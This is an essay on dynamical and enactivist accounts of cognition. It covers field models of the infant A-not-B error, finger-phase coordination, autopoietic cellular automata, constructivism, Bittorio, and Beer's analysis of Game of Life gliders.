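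Piaget took this "A-not-B error" to show that infants do not yet have a firm concept of an object that goes on existing when they cannot see it. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* (Dunn and Bremner, 2019) reviews several findings that cast doubt on this interpretation. Infants of three and a half months look longer when a drawbridge seems to swing through a space where a hidden object stands, and eight-month-olds look longer when someone retrieves a toy from the wrong place. Ten-month-olds err more often if they have to wait 5 seconds than if they can reach at once, but an infant who lacked the concept should do no better by reaching sooner. The finding hardest to reconcile with Piaget's account is that infants sometimes make the error when the toy lies uncovered at B, in full view.

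### A field of possible reaches

Thelen, Schöner, Christian Scheier and Linda Smith proposed an account that does without the object concept. Their model, in *The dynamics of embodiment* (2001), describes how an infant comes to reach in one direction at a particular moment. Its state is an activation field, a number u(x, t) for every direction x in which the infant could reach. The higher the number, the more strongly the infant is inclined to reach that way. In its standard form, such a field obeys

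τ ∂u/∂t = −u + h + S(x, t) + ∫ w(x − x′) f(u(x′, t)) dx′.

Without the last two terms, activation everywhere would drift to the resting level h, a negative number, as coffee drifts to room temperature. S is the sum of the inputs, and Spencer and Schöner (2003) list three in *Bridging the representational gap in the dynamic systems approach to development*. The lids provide a constant input at both A and B. Hiding the toy provides a strong input at one place for a couple of seconds. The memory trace left by the infant's earlier reaches provides an input at A.

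The integral is the interaction term, through which points in the field affect one another. The function f is near 0 where activation is low and near 1 where it is high, so only active points have much effect. The weight w is positive for neighbouring directions and negative for distant ones. An active point therefore excites its neighbours, which excite it in return, and suppresses activity further away. This produces a localised peak of activation.

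### Why one peak fades and another lasts

The field has a variable for every direction, but one can see how it works from the activation at A and B alone. Let u be the activation at one of them, with time in seconds, and suppose that

du/dt = −u − 2 + S + c f(u),

where f(u) is 1 when u is above zero and 0 otherwise, and c is how strongly an active region excites itself. Let each lid contribute 0.5 to S, the memory of earlier reaches 0.7 at A, and the hiding of the toy 4 at B. These numbers only keep the arithmetic easy, and the equation leaves out the inhibition between A and B.

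After the toy has disappeared, B receives only the 0.5 from its lid. If B is inactive, it settles at −1.5. If it is active, it also excites itself and moves toward c − 1.5. When c is less than 1.5, this value is below zero, so B has a single attractor and any activity dies out. When c is greater than 1.5, B has two attractors, and a peak can sustain itself after the event that caused it has ended. This change is a bifurcation, and on this account it is the main difference between nine-month-old and twelve-month-old infants.

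On the first B trial for a young infant (c = 1), activation starts at −1.5 for B and −0.8 for A, which is higher because of the memory of earlier reaches. Between seconds 2 and 4 the experimenter waves the toy at B and hides it, and activation at B climbs to about 2.7. It then falls, dropping below the level at A about 2.6 seconds after the toy is hidden. By second 10, when the infant is allowed to reach, B is back to nearly −1.5 and A is still at −0.8, so the infant reaches for A. If the box had come within reach one second after the hiding, activation would have been higher at B, which fits the effect of delay.

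For an older infant, c is 2 and the inputs are the same. B rises to about 3.5, then falls only to 0.5 after the toy disappears and stays there, so the infant reaches for B. Spencer and Schöner's simulations of the whole field give the same result for the same sequence of events, and a small change in the interaction is enough to switch the field from one kind of behaviour to the other.

The inputs do not change during the delay, so the field, unlike Beer's agent, has time to settle on an attractor. In the older infant, which attractor the field settles on depends on what has just happened. Even at twelve months, a hiding event too faint to raise activation at B above zero would leave no lasting peak. Spencer and Schöner doubt that development is an all-or-none change, since strong enough input can also produce a self-sustaining peak.

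### Standing up, and hiding nothing

In this model, the infant brings a memory of reaching to the B trial, so the error should depend on the body. Smith, Thelen and two colleagues tested this in 1999 by changing infants' posture between the trials, for instance from sitting to standing. Infants of 8 to 10 months, who would normally err, were less likely to reach for A after the change. Spencer and Schöner conclude that the bias depends partly on how the arm has to move to reach A. In the arithmetic above, the memory of reaching while seated would contribute less than 0.7 for an infant who is now standing.

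In other experiments from the same work, the experimenter hid nothing and only drew the infant's attention to one lid and then the other. Infants still made the error. This is hard for Piaget's reading to explain, because an infant cannot be mistaken about where a hidden object is if nothing is hidden. The result is consistent with the model, because its equation has a term for events that draw attention to a place but none for a toy.

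Errors made with the toy in full view are harder for the model to explain than its defenders suggest. Dunn and Bremner think it can explain them, because activation from reaches to A is strong while activation from watching the action at B fades. But a visible toy keeps providing input at B, so the memory of A must outweigh that input. It may well do so, since a toy lying still is less striking than one that somebody waves, but the model does not fix the strengths of its inputs in advance.

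A better test comes from children who are too old to make the error. When they watch someone bury a toy in a long sandbox, there are no lids to mark the spot, so nothing in the field holds the peak in place. The memory of earlier reaches excites the peak more on the side nearer A, so it should drift towards A, and drift further with a longer delay. Two-year-olds did err in that direction. In a similar task with targets 20 degrees apart, three-year-olds were about 10 degrees off after a delay of 10 seconds, six- and eleven-year-olds 2 to 4 degrees, and adults 1 or 2. The errors grew with the delay, as the model implies. Piaget's account gives no reason to expect such errors in children who plainly had the object concept.

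The developmental neuroscientist Adele Diamond objected in *Looking closely at infants* that Thelen's group had used a procedure that differs from the A-not-B task in several key respects and had dismissed the prefrontal cortex too easily. On Diamond's account, an infant must remember B and also inhibit a habit of reaching for A, and infants occasionally look at B while reaching for A. The evidence about looking is mixed. In one study that Dunn and Bremner reviewed, infants who only watched looked at the correct place while infants who reached did not, but Smith and colleagues found that infants generally looked where they reached. Researchers now often use the task in a way that fits Diamond's reading. According to *Executive functioning in the first 24 months*, it is among the most widely used indicators of early executive function, which includes working memory and inhibitory control.

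### Connections that remember, and adults who mislead

The psychologist Yuko Munakata explained the error in 1998 with a neural network that has two kinds of memory. Each reach to A strengthens the connections that led to it, which leaves a latent memory. Seeing the toy go into B produces an active memory, a pattern of firing that units sustain by exciting one another through recurrent connections. These connections get stronger with age, until the active memory of B can last through the delay and override the latent memory of A. The network also has separate outputs for looking and reaching. The looking output can respond throughout the trial, but the reaching output has to wait until the box is close, by which time the memory of B has weakened, so the network can look at B and still reach to A.

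Much of Munakata's network is the field model in another notation. Its recurrent connections correspond to the interaction term, and its strengthened connections correspond to the memory input. Spencer and Schöner expect such differences between the two approaches largely to disappear. They concede that their own approach has no well-developed theory of learning, whereas Munakata's network changes its connections as it runs. A field treats directions as a continuum, but Munakata's network has separate units for a few locations, so a memory in it cannot shift ten degrees towards A.

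Adults who run the task usually make eye contact with the infant and talk to them. In 2008, József Topál and colleagues proposed that infants make the error because they take this as a lesson that the toy is found at A. When the experimenter behaved as usual, 81 per cent of infants made the error. This dropped to 48 per cent when the experimenter sat sideways and did not communicate, and to 41 per cent when the objects moved through a curtain that hid the experimenter.

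Dunn and Bremner point out that 48 and 41 per cent are about what random reaching would give. It is unusual for an adult to turn away and ignore an infant, and the infants may have been too distracted to follow the toy. Dunn and Bremner kept closer to the standard task, testing 48 nine-month-olds in three groups. On B trials the experimenter looked at the midline, at B or at A, depending on the group. Few infants searched wrongly when the experimenter looked at B, and infants kept making the error for more trials in a row when the experimenter looked at A.

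The gaze result supports the social account but is compatible with the dynamic field model, in which an adult's gaze can be one more input at B. The two accounts differ on what the infant retains from the A trials. According to Topál and colleagues, the infant learns something about a place, which standing up should not undo. According to Thelen and colleagues, the infant retains a trace of the movement, and eye contact during the A trials matters only if it strengthens that trace. The effect of changing posture therefore favours the field model, although the effect of communication favours the social account. An experiment that varied both would be more informative than the separate experiments have been.

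### Is the peak a representation?

Thelen and Smith's approach grew out of the study of movement. Spencer and Schöner recall that it began with a strong stance against representation, aimed largely at theories in which the brain stores symbolic programs for moving. *The dynamics of embodiment* questions whether the error reveals infants' concepts "or other static mental structures". Smith (2005) still held that knowledge may be inseparable from the real-time processes of perceiving, remembering, attending and acting. If that is right, there is no fact about what a nine-month-old really knows about the toy beyond what the infant does in one situation or another.

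Spencer and Schöner, writing two years after the field model, accept what they call representational states, and expect some readers to consider this heresy. They compare three reaches for a coffee cup. A person is certain where to reach when the cup stands alone in plain view, less certain when it stands among identical cups, and reliant on memory when it is hidden behind a stack of journal articles. The movement can be identical in all three cases. Equations for the movement of the hand cannot describe the differences, because the hand always has a definite position, whereas information about a target can be vague or missing. The hand must also pass through the space between two positions, whereas a person can think of the far left target and then the far right one without thinking of everything in between.

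An activation field can be flat or have several humps, and a peak on the left can die away while another grows on the right. Spencer and Schöner define a representational state as one in which a pattern of neural activation that reflects some event recurs without the input that specified the event. They avoid the noun "representation", which suggests to them a static thing in the head.

By this definition the older infant's peak qualifies. It also passes the absence test, because it persists after the toy is out of sight and the infant reaches to where the peak is. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* gives the A-not-B error as an example of embodied action, along with an outfielder who runs to catch a ball without simulating its flight. But the outfielder can watch the ball, and seeing it replaces the simulation, while the infant facing two identical lids sees nothing that could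 replace the memory of B.

The peak also does well on the stand-in test, since activation at B affects reaching in place of the sight of the toy and corresponds to a definite location. It is less clear what exactly the activation stands in for. Thelen and colleagues called their field a motor planning field, and Spencer and Schöner renamed it a working memory field. The label matters for the error test because a memory that the toy is at B can be false, while a plan to reach for B can be bad but not false. The experiments without a toy support calling it a plan, since infants behaved in much the same way when they had nothing to remember.

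In the model, the young infant is not mistaken about where the toy is. The activation at B has faded, so the infant has forgotten the toy's location and falls back on habit. In the sandbox, a three-year-old's activation peak is still there after ten seconds and still guides the search, but it has moved to a place where the toy is not. The child finds this out by digging. Because the child wants the toy, the toy's location settles whether the search was right, and no designer or scoring rule has to supply the standard. Hutto and Myin could still say that coming up with an empty handful of sand is a failure and not a falsehood, but they would have to explain how a memory can be off by a measurable angle without being wrong about anything.

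Dunn and Bremner conclude from the infants' looks at the experimenter that the infants expected to find the toy where they searched. If they are right, the young infant's reach for A involves an expectation, which can be false, so the reach is more than a habit of the arm and the single field leaves something out. Their conclusion also counts against Diamond's view that the infant knows the toy is at B but cannot stop the hand.

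Symons (2001), in *Explanation, Representation and the Dynamical Hypothesis*, argues that psychologists cannot do without talk of representation, but can treat linguistic and representational structures as targets towards which individual brains develop, rather than as items inside those brains. This account fits sentences and numbers better than it fits the peak, which is an item inside the model with a position and a height.

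### Two fingers and a law

Whether the infant contains such an item depends on how one interprets the model. If the equation merely summarises where infants reach, a peak in it is not a state of the infant. Philosophers have mostly debated this using a different example, the movement of two fingers.

In the 1980s the neuroscientist Scott Kelso asked adults to wag both index fingers rhythmically, either together or in alternation. At a comfortable speed they could do both. As they went faster, the alternating pattern became more and more variable, until they slipped into moving the fingers together. Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz (1985) described this with one variable, the relative phase φ, which is 0 when the fingers move together and 180 degrees when they alternate:

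dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Moving together is always an attractor, but alternating is one only while b/a is above a quarter. Near the alternating pattern, at 180 degrees, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate 4b − a. With a = 1, the disturbance halves in 0.23 units of time when b = 1 and takes fifteen times as long when b = 0.3. The alternating pattern should therefore become less steady before it disappears, as Kelso observed. Kelso and Pier-Giorgio Zanone later had people practise a phase of 90 degrees, which they could not hold at first. Afterwards, some of them were drawn towards 90 degrees even when they tried to move their fingers together or in alternation.

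Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein (2008) argue in *After the Philosophy of Mind* that a model of this kind explains a phenomenon if it describes it accurately and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. The model resembles a law of nature, from which one derives the event. David Kaplan and Carl Craver (2011) disagree in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. They require that at least some of the variables in an explanatory model correspond to parts, activities or arrangements of the mechanism that produces the behaviour, and that the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. The relative phase is a feature of the behaviour, and a and b correspond to nothing in the muscles or the nervous system. On their view, the equation describes the behaviour precisely but does not explain it.

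Prediction alone is not enough, since someone could compile a tide table from old records and predict high water without knowing anything about the moon. The finger equation does more than a tide table, because it specifies how the pattern will respond to disturbances and changes of speed. Spencer and Schöner also argue in its favour that a metronome and a weight on one limb can each shift the phase between two limbs, and that a description in terms of muscles or hearing would miss what the two cases have in common.

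They reply to the charge that such models only describe behaviour. Every model, they say, requires a choice of variables, and even one that describes neurons by their membrane potentials leaves out the finer chemistry. The right level is the one at which something differs between stable and unstable behaviour. If the membranes work the same way in both cases, a model of them is at the wrong level. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only the smallest parts explain, but Kaplan and Craver do not think that, and what they ask for is compatible with a choice of level.

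In *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, Carlos Zednik (2011) argues that some dynamical models describe mechanisms, so the dispute should not be about dynamical models as a class. His examples are the field model and Beer's agent. The field model distinguishes the sight of the lids, the trace of earlier reaches and the field that integrates them, and it specifies how each affects the next. Some of these parts lie outside the infant's head, and Zednik sees no reason to exclude them from the mechanism.

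The best evidence that the field corresponds to something in a brain comes from recordings in the cortex of monkeys. Many neurons there fire most for one preferred direction and less for others. When researchers order these neurons by preferred direction, their activity forms a distribution that they can compare with the peaks of a field. In motor and premotor cortex, this activity begins to build up when a cue gives advance notice of the movement. Neurons in prefrontal cortex show similar tuning. Diamond and Patricia Goldman-Rakic had found that adult monkeys with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex make the A-not-B error after delays of a few seconds. This result is as consistent with a self-sustaining peak in that region as with Diamond's account of memory and inhibition.

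Nobody has measured such a peak in a ten-month-old reaching for a toy, so for infants the field remains a hypothesis about a mechanism. The field also does not explain the development it was meant to explain. In the simulations, the interaction grows stronger between the ages of nine and twelve months because the modellers increase it.

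## Self-producing cellular automata and the constructivist argument

The models described so far all start with an agent already defined. Beer specified the catcher as a disc with seven rays, and the field model assumes an infant who reaches. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela instead asked what makes a living thing a separate unit. Their answer led them to a much more general argument against inner representation, which applies to every organism, including the scientists who study other organisms.

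### A membrane that repairs itself

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, which keep the network going and mark it off as a unit in space. Their main example is the cell, whose reactions produce molecules. Some of these take part in the same reactions, and others form the membrane that holds the cell together. The definition does not include reproduction, because a unit must exist before it can reproduce. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, points out that mules are alive although they cannot reproduce.

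To illustrate the idea, Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe programmed a cellular automaton, a square grid on which substrate, catalysts and links move about at random. Most elements are substrate, the raw material, and at least one is a catalyst. When two neighbouring substrate elements lie next to a catalyst, they fuse into a link and leave a hole where one of them was. Links that meet can bond into chains, and bonded links stop moving. At each step, every link, free or bonded, has the same small probability of disintegrating into substrate.

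Sometimes a chain closes into a ring with a catalyst inside, although none of the automaton's rules is about rings. Substrate can pass through a single layer of bonded links, but catalysts and free links cannot. Substrate therefore enters the ring, and the links that the catalyst makes from it stay inside. When a link in the ring falls apart, a free link eventually drifts into the gap and bonds. After a while, the ring may contain none of its original links but still surround the same catalyst.

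The three researchers found that each link's probability of decay had to be below about 0.01 per step for any ring to last. At that rate, a ring of ten links, about the smallest with any space inside, loses one every ten steps on average, and a ring of twenty loses one every five. Each catalyst makes at most one link per step, and the link has to reach the gap by chance, so large rings break faster than they can be repaired.

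When McMullin and Varela (1997) rebuilt the model, they found that it depended on a rule missing from the original paper. The rule, which they recovered from unpublished source code, stops free links from bonding near an existing chain. Without it, links inside the ring bond to each other too early, stop moving, and never reach a gap in the ring.

The 1974 paper ends with a six-point test for whether something is autopoietic. The criteria include whether the unit has a boundary and whether its own components produce that boundary. Nothing in the automaton produces catalysts, so the model would fail if the last point did not exempt components that are permanent and necessary for producing the others. *Autopoiesis* also requires a boundary in space. *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality* (2024) questions this requirement, using its own computational model.

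Heylighen and Busseniers (2022), in *Modeling Autopoiesis and Cognition with Reaction Networks*, describe autopoietic organisations as attractors: reaction networks that, once started, produce whatever they need to continue. The ring fits this description only loosely. Random decay will eventually open more gaps than the free links can fill, so strictly speaking the ring is a very long transient rather than an attractor. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, object to a similar step in Friston's theory of active inference, which characterises an organism by a set of states that it keeps returning to. They argue that an organism's history can change which states are open to it.

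### Closed but not sealed

Varela called a network operationally closed if each process in it depends on other processes in the network and helps to make others possible. The ring is repaired with free links, the supply of free links at the ring depends on the catalyst staying nearby, and the ring keeps the catalyst there. An operationally closed network can still exchange material with its surroundings, as the ring does when substrate continually passes through it.

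Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's organisation, the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, from its structure, which is its actual components and all the relations among them. When a link in the ring falls apart, the ring's structure changes, but its organisation stays the same as long as another link fills the gap. If none does, the unit no longer exists.

A system persists only as long as its structural changes fit those of its surroundings. Maturana and Varela call this structural coupling. They call the set of interactions that a system can undergo without losing its identity its *cognitive domain*. By this definition a bacterium has cognition, and a nervous system only enlarges the range of interactions an organism can survive. Beer, who later worked the idea out for a concrete case, admits that "cognitive domain" is a controversial term and offers "domain of interactions"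 as a neutral substitute.

### The argument from structure to the observer

The constructivist argument starts from the premise that a system's response to an event depends on the system's structure at that moment. A football and a dog, for example, respond differently to the same kick. The surroundings can therefore trigger a change in a system but cannot specify what the change will be. Maturana and Varela conclude that the surroundings do not instruct the system and that no ready-made information passes into it from outside. An observer who can see both the system and its surroundings may notice that the two correspond and say that the system "has information" about the world, but this is the observer's description and plays no part in how the system works.

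Maturana came to this view through research on colour. In the 1960s Maturana, Gabriela Uribe and Samy Frenk tried to match the activity of retinal cells to the wavelengths of light that reached the eye, but could not do so for colours as people see them. For example, if a red lamp and a white lamp shine on a wall from different sides and someone's hand blocks the red one, only white light falls on the hand's shadow, yet the shadow looks blue-green. They found a match when they compared the activity of the retina with the names people give to the colours they see. Maturana recounts this in the introduction to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980). Maturana concluded that one should study the nervous system as a closed network, in which activity leads to more activity, and set out this view at length in *The Organization of the Living* (1974).

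Maturana and Varela make the same point by comparison with a submarine. Its navigator has spent a lifetime inside and has never seen the sea. People on the shore watch the submarine avoid the reefs and surface smoothly, and they radio their congratulations. The puzzled navigator replies that there were no reefs, only dials whose readings had to stay in certain relations and levers for keeping them there.

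Neither the colour research nor the submarine analogy establishes that no information comes in. Warm air triggers the rise of mercury in a thermometer, but the structure of the mercury and the glass determines that response, and the same air would affect a block of wood quite differently. Anyone who knows the instrument can still read the air's temperature from it. Every measuring device's response is determined by its structure, so this premise cannot show that a response carries no information about its cause. It does show that a response does not supply its own interpretation.

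Much the same is true of the navigator. The submarine avoids the reefs because its depth gauge and sonar respond to the sea floor, and if the gauge sticks, the submarine runs aground. The dials stand in for the reefs whether or not the navigator has heard of reefs, just as Bechtel thought the governor's arms stand in for the speed of the engine. A constructivist can reply that engineers who knew about reefs built those dials and that nobody did this for an animal. The reply is good, but it shifts the dispute to whether evolution and learning can do what the engineers did, which the premise about structure does not settle.

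Ernst von Glasersfeld's version of the argument is more careful, because it concerns what a knower can check. Suppose a blind person has to cross a wood to reach a river. After a thousand crossings, the walker knows many paths that work but has no picture of the wood. Von Glasersfeld calls these paths viable. The walker can't tell whether they match the wood, because that would require seeing the wood and comparing them with it. Likewise, we can't compare a theory that has survived every test so far with reality itself to check whether they match.

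The walker cannot compare the paths with the wood, but the paths still carry information about it. No tree stands on any stretch that the walker has crossed safely. After a thousand crossings, a map of the paths would leave small gaps, and the trees would have to be in them. The walker may not know what a tree is, but knows many places where there are no obstacles. Von Glasersfeld's argument rules out certainty that the map is complete, but many people who believe in inner representations never claimed that certainty.

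Critics have also called the position idealism, the doctrine that only minds and their contents exist. Von Glasersfeld does not deny that there is a reality and says only that we meet it where our ways of acting fail. But attributing a failure to reality rather than to the knower is already a claim about reality. The biological version has a similar difficulty, because it rests on findings about retinas and cells, which are themselves constructions of observers. In Beer's account of the theory, bringing the observer into science "takes out an enormous explanatory loan", which Maturana and Varela repay by explaining observers as living systems that have language. Since observers also produce this explanation, it can make the position consistent, but it gives someone who does not already hold it little reason to adopt it.

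### The square root of an object

Heinz von Foerster offered a mathematical picture of how a stable world might arise for a knower with no direct access to it. He directed the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, and Varela, Maturana and Uribe thanked its members for help with their paper. In his illustration, someone enters any positive number into a pocket calculator and presses the square-root key repeatedly. Starting from 16, the display goes through 4, 2, 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09. Starting from 0.0001, it goes through 0.01, 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.75. Both sequences settle at 1.

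Von Foerster called such a stable result an eigenvalue, or an eigenbehaviour when the result is a way of acting. On this account, an object is what remains the same through a person's repeated operations. When a child turns, squeezes, drops and picks up a ball, what the child sees and feels settles into a pattern, and the word "ball" is a token for that pattern.

In mathematical terms, repeated square roots are a dynamical system in which time goes in steps, with the rule

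xₙ₊₁ = √xₙ.

An eigenvalue is a number that the rule leaves unchanged. The square-root rule has two, since √1 = 1 and √0 = 0. Close to 1, each step roughly halves the remaining distance, so 1 is an attractor. But 0 is a repeller, because even a tiny positive number moves away from it. An eigenvalue is therefore an attractor only if it is stable, and von Foerster's objects have to be stable eigenvalues.

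The example has one feature that makes it a poor model of perception. The final 1 has nothing to do with the number that somebody typed in, and the rule has no place for anything outside the calculator. If perceiving worked like this, every object would be the same object. A small change repairs the defect. Let c be some quantity in the world, and let the rule be

xₙ₊₁ = √(c xₙ).

When c is 9 and the starting number is 1, the sequence runs 3, 5.2, 6.8, 7.8 and so on, settling at 9. For any c and any positive start, it settles at c. The stable result is still the product of the knower's own operation, as von Foerster wanted, but it also carries exact information about c.

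With this change, a perceived object can be an attractor in the full sense, if we treat the attractor as belonging to the knower and the thing together and the thing holds still long enough. Perception would require something more, though, because the coffee in the first example also settles at a value set by its surroundings and does not perceive the room. The account also explains little about the ball once it is in a drawer. The operations have stopped by then, but most adults, like the older infants in Piaget's task, still have a ball in mind.

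### Bittorio

Varela (1988), in *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automaton*, applied these ideas to a very small system, a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, whose ends join to form a ring, which gives the system its closure. Varela, Thompson and Rosch, in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), call it Bittorio and drop it into a random soup of 0s and 1s. When a cell meets a 0 or 1 from the soup, it takes on that value. Otherwise, all cells update together by a fixed rule that depends on each cell's own state and those of its two neighbours.

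Varela writes each rule as eight binary digits. The first four give the next state of a cell at 0 when its neighbours are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the last four do the same for a cell at 1. Under rule 10010000, a cell at 0 becomes 1 if its neighbours are alike and otherwise stays at 0, while a cell at 1 always becomes 0. If the whole ring starts at 0, it alternates forever between all 0s and all 1s.

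If the soup changes one cell from 0 to 1, the rule turns this pattern into three 0s in a row among 1s, then back into a single 1 among 0s. The two patterns keep alternating, so the disturbance leaves a permanent mark. If the soup changes the same cell again, the mark disappears within a few steps and the ring flashes as before. However the disturbances are spaced, an odd number of changes at a cell leaves a mark there and an even number leaves none.

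Varela and colleagues describe this Bittorio as a recogniser of odd sequences. With a different rule, it would pick out something else from the same soup, and another of their rings responds to double disturbances. Nobody programmed the ring to look for odd numbers, and nothing in the soup marks sequences as odd. On their account, the ring's closure and history of coupling make odd sequences significant to it, which is a minimal form of interpretation.

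Bittorio's inner state correlates perfectly with whether the number of disturbances was odd, and it lasts after the disturbances have ended. An opponent can therefore accept the description and still call Bittorio a detector whose state represents that fact. But the state fails the stand-in test, because nothing in the ring uses it to deal with the disturbances, and it fails the error test, because it is hard to see what it would mean for the state to be wrong.

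This helps Varela and colleagues less than one might expect. A lamp with a push-button is on after an odd number of presses and off after an even number, but most people would not say that the lamp represents oddness or that odd numbers have significance for it. Bittorio's closure as a ring is supposed to make the difference, but the programmer joined the ends, and nothing in the soup can separate them. Unlike the membrane in the 1974 model, Bittorio cannot fall apart, so no sequence it meets can be good or bad for it.

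The experimenter also describes the soup on its own, before adding the ring, and the soup already contains odd sequences. Once the ring is there, those sequences make a difference to something. A realist can agree, and can say the same of the ultraviolet markings on flowers, which made no difference to any animal until there were eyes that could see them.

In *The Embodied Mind*, Varela, Thompson and Rosch describe two views of cognition, which they call the chicken and egg positions. In the chicken position, the world comes first, with fixed properties that the mind has to recover. In the egg position, the mind comes first and projects its own world. They reject both because each treats cognition as representation, either of an outer order or of an inner one. They argue instead that organism and world specify each other, and that we can study how this happens. This separates them from the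 radical constructivist von Glasersfeld, who holds that we can know only our own experience and refuses to say anything about what lies beyond it.

Varela and Thompson also use colour as their example. A common theory holds that the eye estimates how much light of each wavelength a surface reflects, which stays the same when the lighting changes. This answers Maturana's argument from the shadow, because the eye could be tracking the surface rather than the wavelengths that reach it, and could make mistakes under unusual lamps. Varela and Thompson reply that the surfaces people call red share no single pattern of reflectance. People group them together because of how human eyes respond to them, and an animal with different light-sensitive cells, such as a pigeon, would group them differently. This strongly supports the view that colour categories depend on the perceiver, but reflectance is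 still a property of each surface, and an eye may be right or wrong about it.

### All the worlds a glider can survive

Beer saw that a simple enough universe would allow an exact version of these ideas. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off. At each step, an off cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, and an on cell stays on only if two or three of its neighbours are on. A glider is a pattern of five on cells that returns to its original shape after four steps, one square further along the diagonal.

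Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, counts the off cells around a glider's five on cells as part of the glider, because it cannot continue unless they are off. These off cells form its boundary. A glider alternates between two shapes, a wedge and a rocket. Each can point in four directions and be left- or right-handed, which gives 16 states.

It is debatable whether a pattern such as a glider produces itself. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer found that gliders meet both of Maturana and Varela's conditions, closure and a boundary. So do blinkers, which flip back and forth, and blocks, which are squares of four on cells that never change. *Autopoiesis* held that every autopoietic system is alive, a claim that is hard to keep if Beer's reading of the conditions is right. The glider can still be used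 to test what follows from the definition.

A glider is surrounded by 24 cells, so there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible immediate surroundings. Beer tried all of them on both of the glider's shapes, the wedge and the rocket. Only 93,788 leave a glider alive in at least one shape. The wedge survives 72,440 and the rocket 22,496. These surroundings fall into six classes, according to which state the glider goes into next. Two of the classes have the same effect as empty space. Another contains 8,192 arrangements, all of which reverse a wedge's direction. They all leave the glider in the same state, so its later behavior cannot depend on which one it met.

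An arrangement of surroundings from what Beer calls the blue class reorients a wedge but destroys a rocket. This is a quantitative example of Maturana and Varela's premise, because the outcome depends on the glider's state as well as on what it meets. Beer adds that the six classes do not exist as categories in the universe until there is a glider, and compares them to what the biologist Jakob von Uexküll called an animal's *Umwelt*, the world as it exists for that animal.

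Beer's own calculations also show that triggering can carry information. Someone who knows that a glider started as a particular wedge, and sees its state one step later, can tell which of four classes it met, and so gains two bits of information. After five steps, the glider could have met any of 208 sequences of classes but can be in only 16 states, so its present state leaves most of its past undetermined.

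Those figures assume that an experimenter chooses the surroundings afresh at each step. In the game itself, the surroundings follow the same rules as the glider, and each affects the other. Beer set up every survivable arrangement around a glider in an otherwise empty grid and let each one run. Of the 72,440 arrangements that a wedge survives for one step, it survives only 4,458 for two steps and 2,241 for more than ten. Only five of the 208 sequences occur. These five end in different states, so the whole sequence can be worked out from the state at any later time. Here structural coupling, which constructivists offer as an alternative to information about the world, leaves a perfect record of the past.

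A constructivist can point out that Beer reads the record from outside the grid, knows the starting state, and has chosen which histories count as possible and how likely each one is. Beer acknowledges that other choices would give other results. An observer makes a comparable choice in a belief map, which assigns to each inner state of a system the states of the environment that the system is supposed to consider possible. But once the rules and starting conditions are given, the number of sequences that occur does not depend on anyone's choice. The better objection is that the glider does not use the record. Its state affects what it can survive next, but the state would have the same effect without any correlation with the past. The glider's state therefore gets the same result on the stand-in test as Bittorio's mark.

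Maturana and Varela also hoped to explain communication as mutual triggering. Beer found that two gliders alone in a grid can only pass each other unchanged or collide destructively. A glider is deflected only if cells are on in at least two separate places around it, and another glider touches it in only one. With some extra cells turned on nearby, Beer found a pair that deflect each other once and then travel on together, overlapping at the edges and a quarter turn out of step. After that first meeting, each continues exactly as it would alone.

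### Possible lives

Beer (2019), in *Bittorio revisited*, then described both halves of the coupling, treating a glider and its surroundings as input-driven systems. One graph shows how the glider's state changes under each kind of surroundings, and another shows how the surroundings change under each state of the glider. The glider's possible lives are the paths that both graphs allow, and in small enough universes Beer could list them all.

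Beer also related these lives to the behaviour of the universe as a whole. A finite grid whose edges wrap around has a finite number of states, and each state leads to exactly one next state, so every history must end in a cycle. A glider alone on an 8 by 8 grid, for instance, returns to where it started after 32 steps. The glider considered separately need not end in a cycle, since its surroundings may carry it anywhere or destroy it. Any attractors in such a toy universe therefore belong to the glider and its surroundings together.

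Unlike Bittorio, a glider can perish. Enactivists call this property precariousness, and Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish three kinds of it: fragility of the system as a whole, fragility of its component processes, and thermodynamic fragility. In each case, they argue, the important distinction is between features the modeller builds in and features that emerge, because only emergent features can disintegrate without upkeep. By this standard, the 1974 automaton is only partly precarious, since its membrane emerges and can fail but its catalyst is stipulated to be indestructible.

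Anything that can perish persists in some conditions and not in others. Ashby drew the line between them using essential variables such as blood pressure, whose limits the scientist looks up or stipulates. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, derived this line for the glider from the glider's own organisation. They began with its processes, each of which takes a block of nine cells and turns the middle one on, turns it off, or leaves it unchanged. The products serve as ingredients for other processes. The full organisation has 352 processes with 5,912 links between them, and 32 of the processes lie outside the closure because they only shed waste.

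The network does not specify where anything is, but each process fixes the relative positions of nine cells, and the three researchers fitted these pieces together. This gave them the glider's 16 states and the same map of survivable surroundings that Beer had obtained in 2014 by trying all 16.8 million possibilities. To separate the arrangements in which the glider persists from those in which it perishes, they also had to include the next layer of cells, because a moving glider enters squares that its immediate surroundings used to occupy. For every arrangement in which the glider survives the next step, there are nearly 800 in which it does not. *Resilient Life* (2020) similarly reports that few autopoietic patterns in the Game of Life recover from disturbances.

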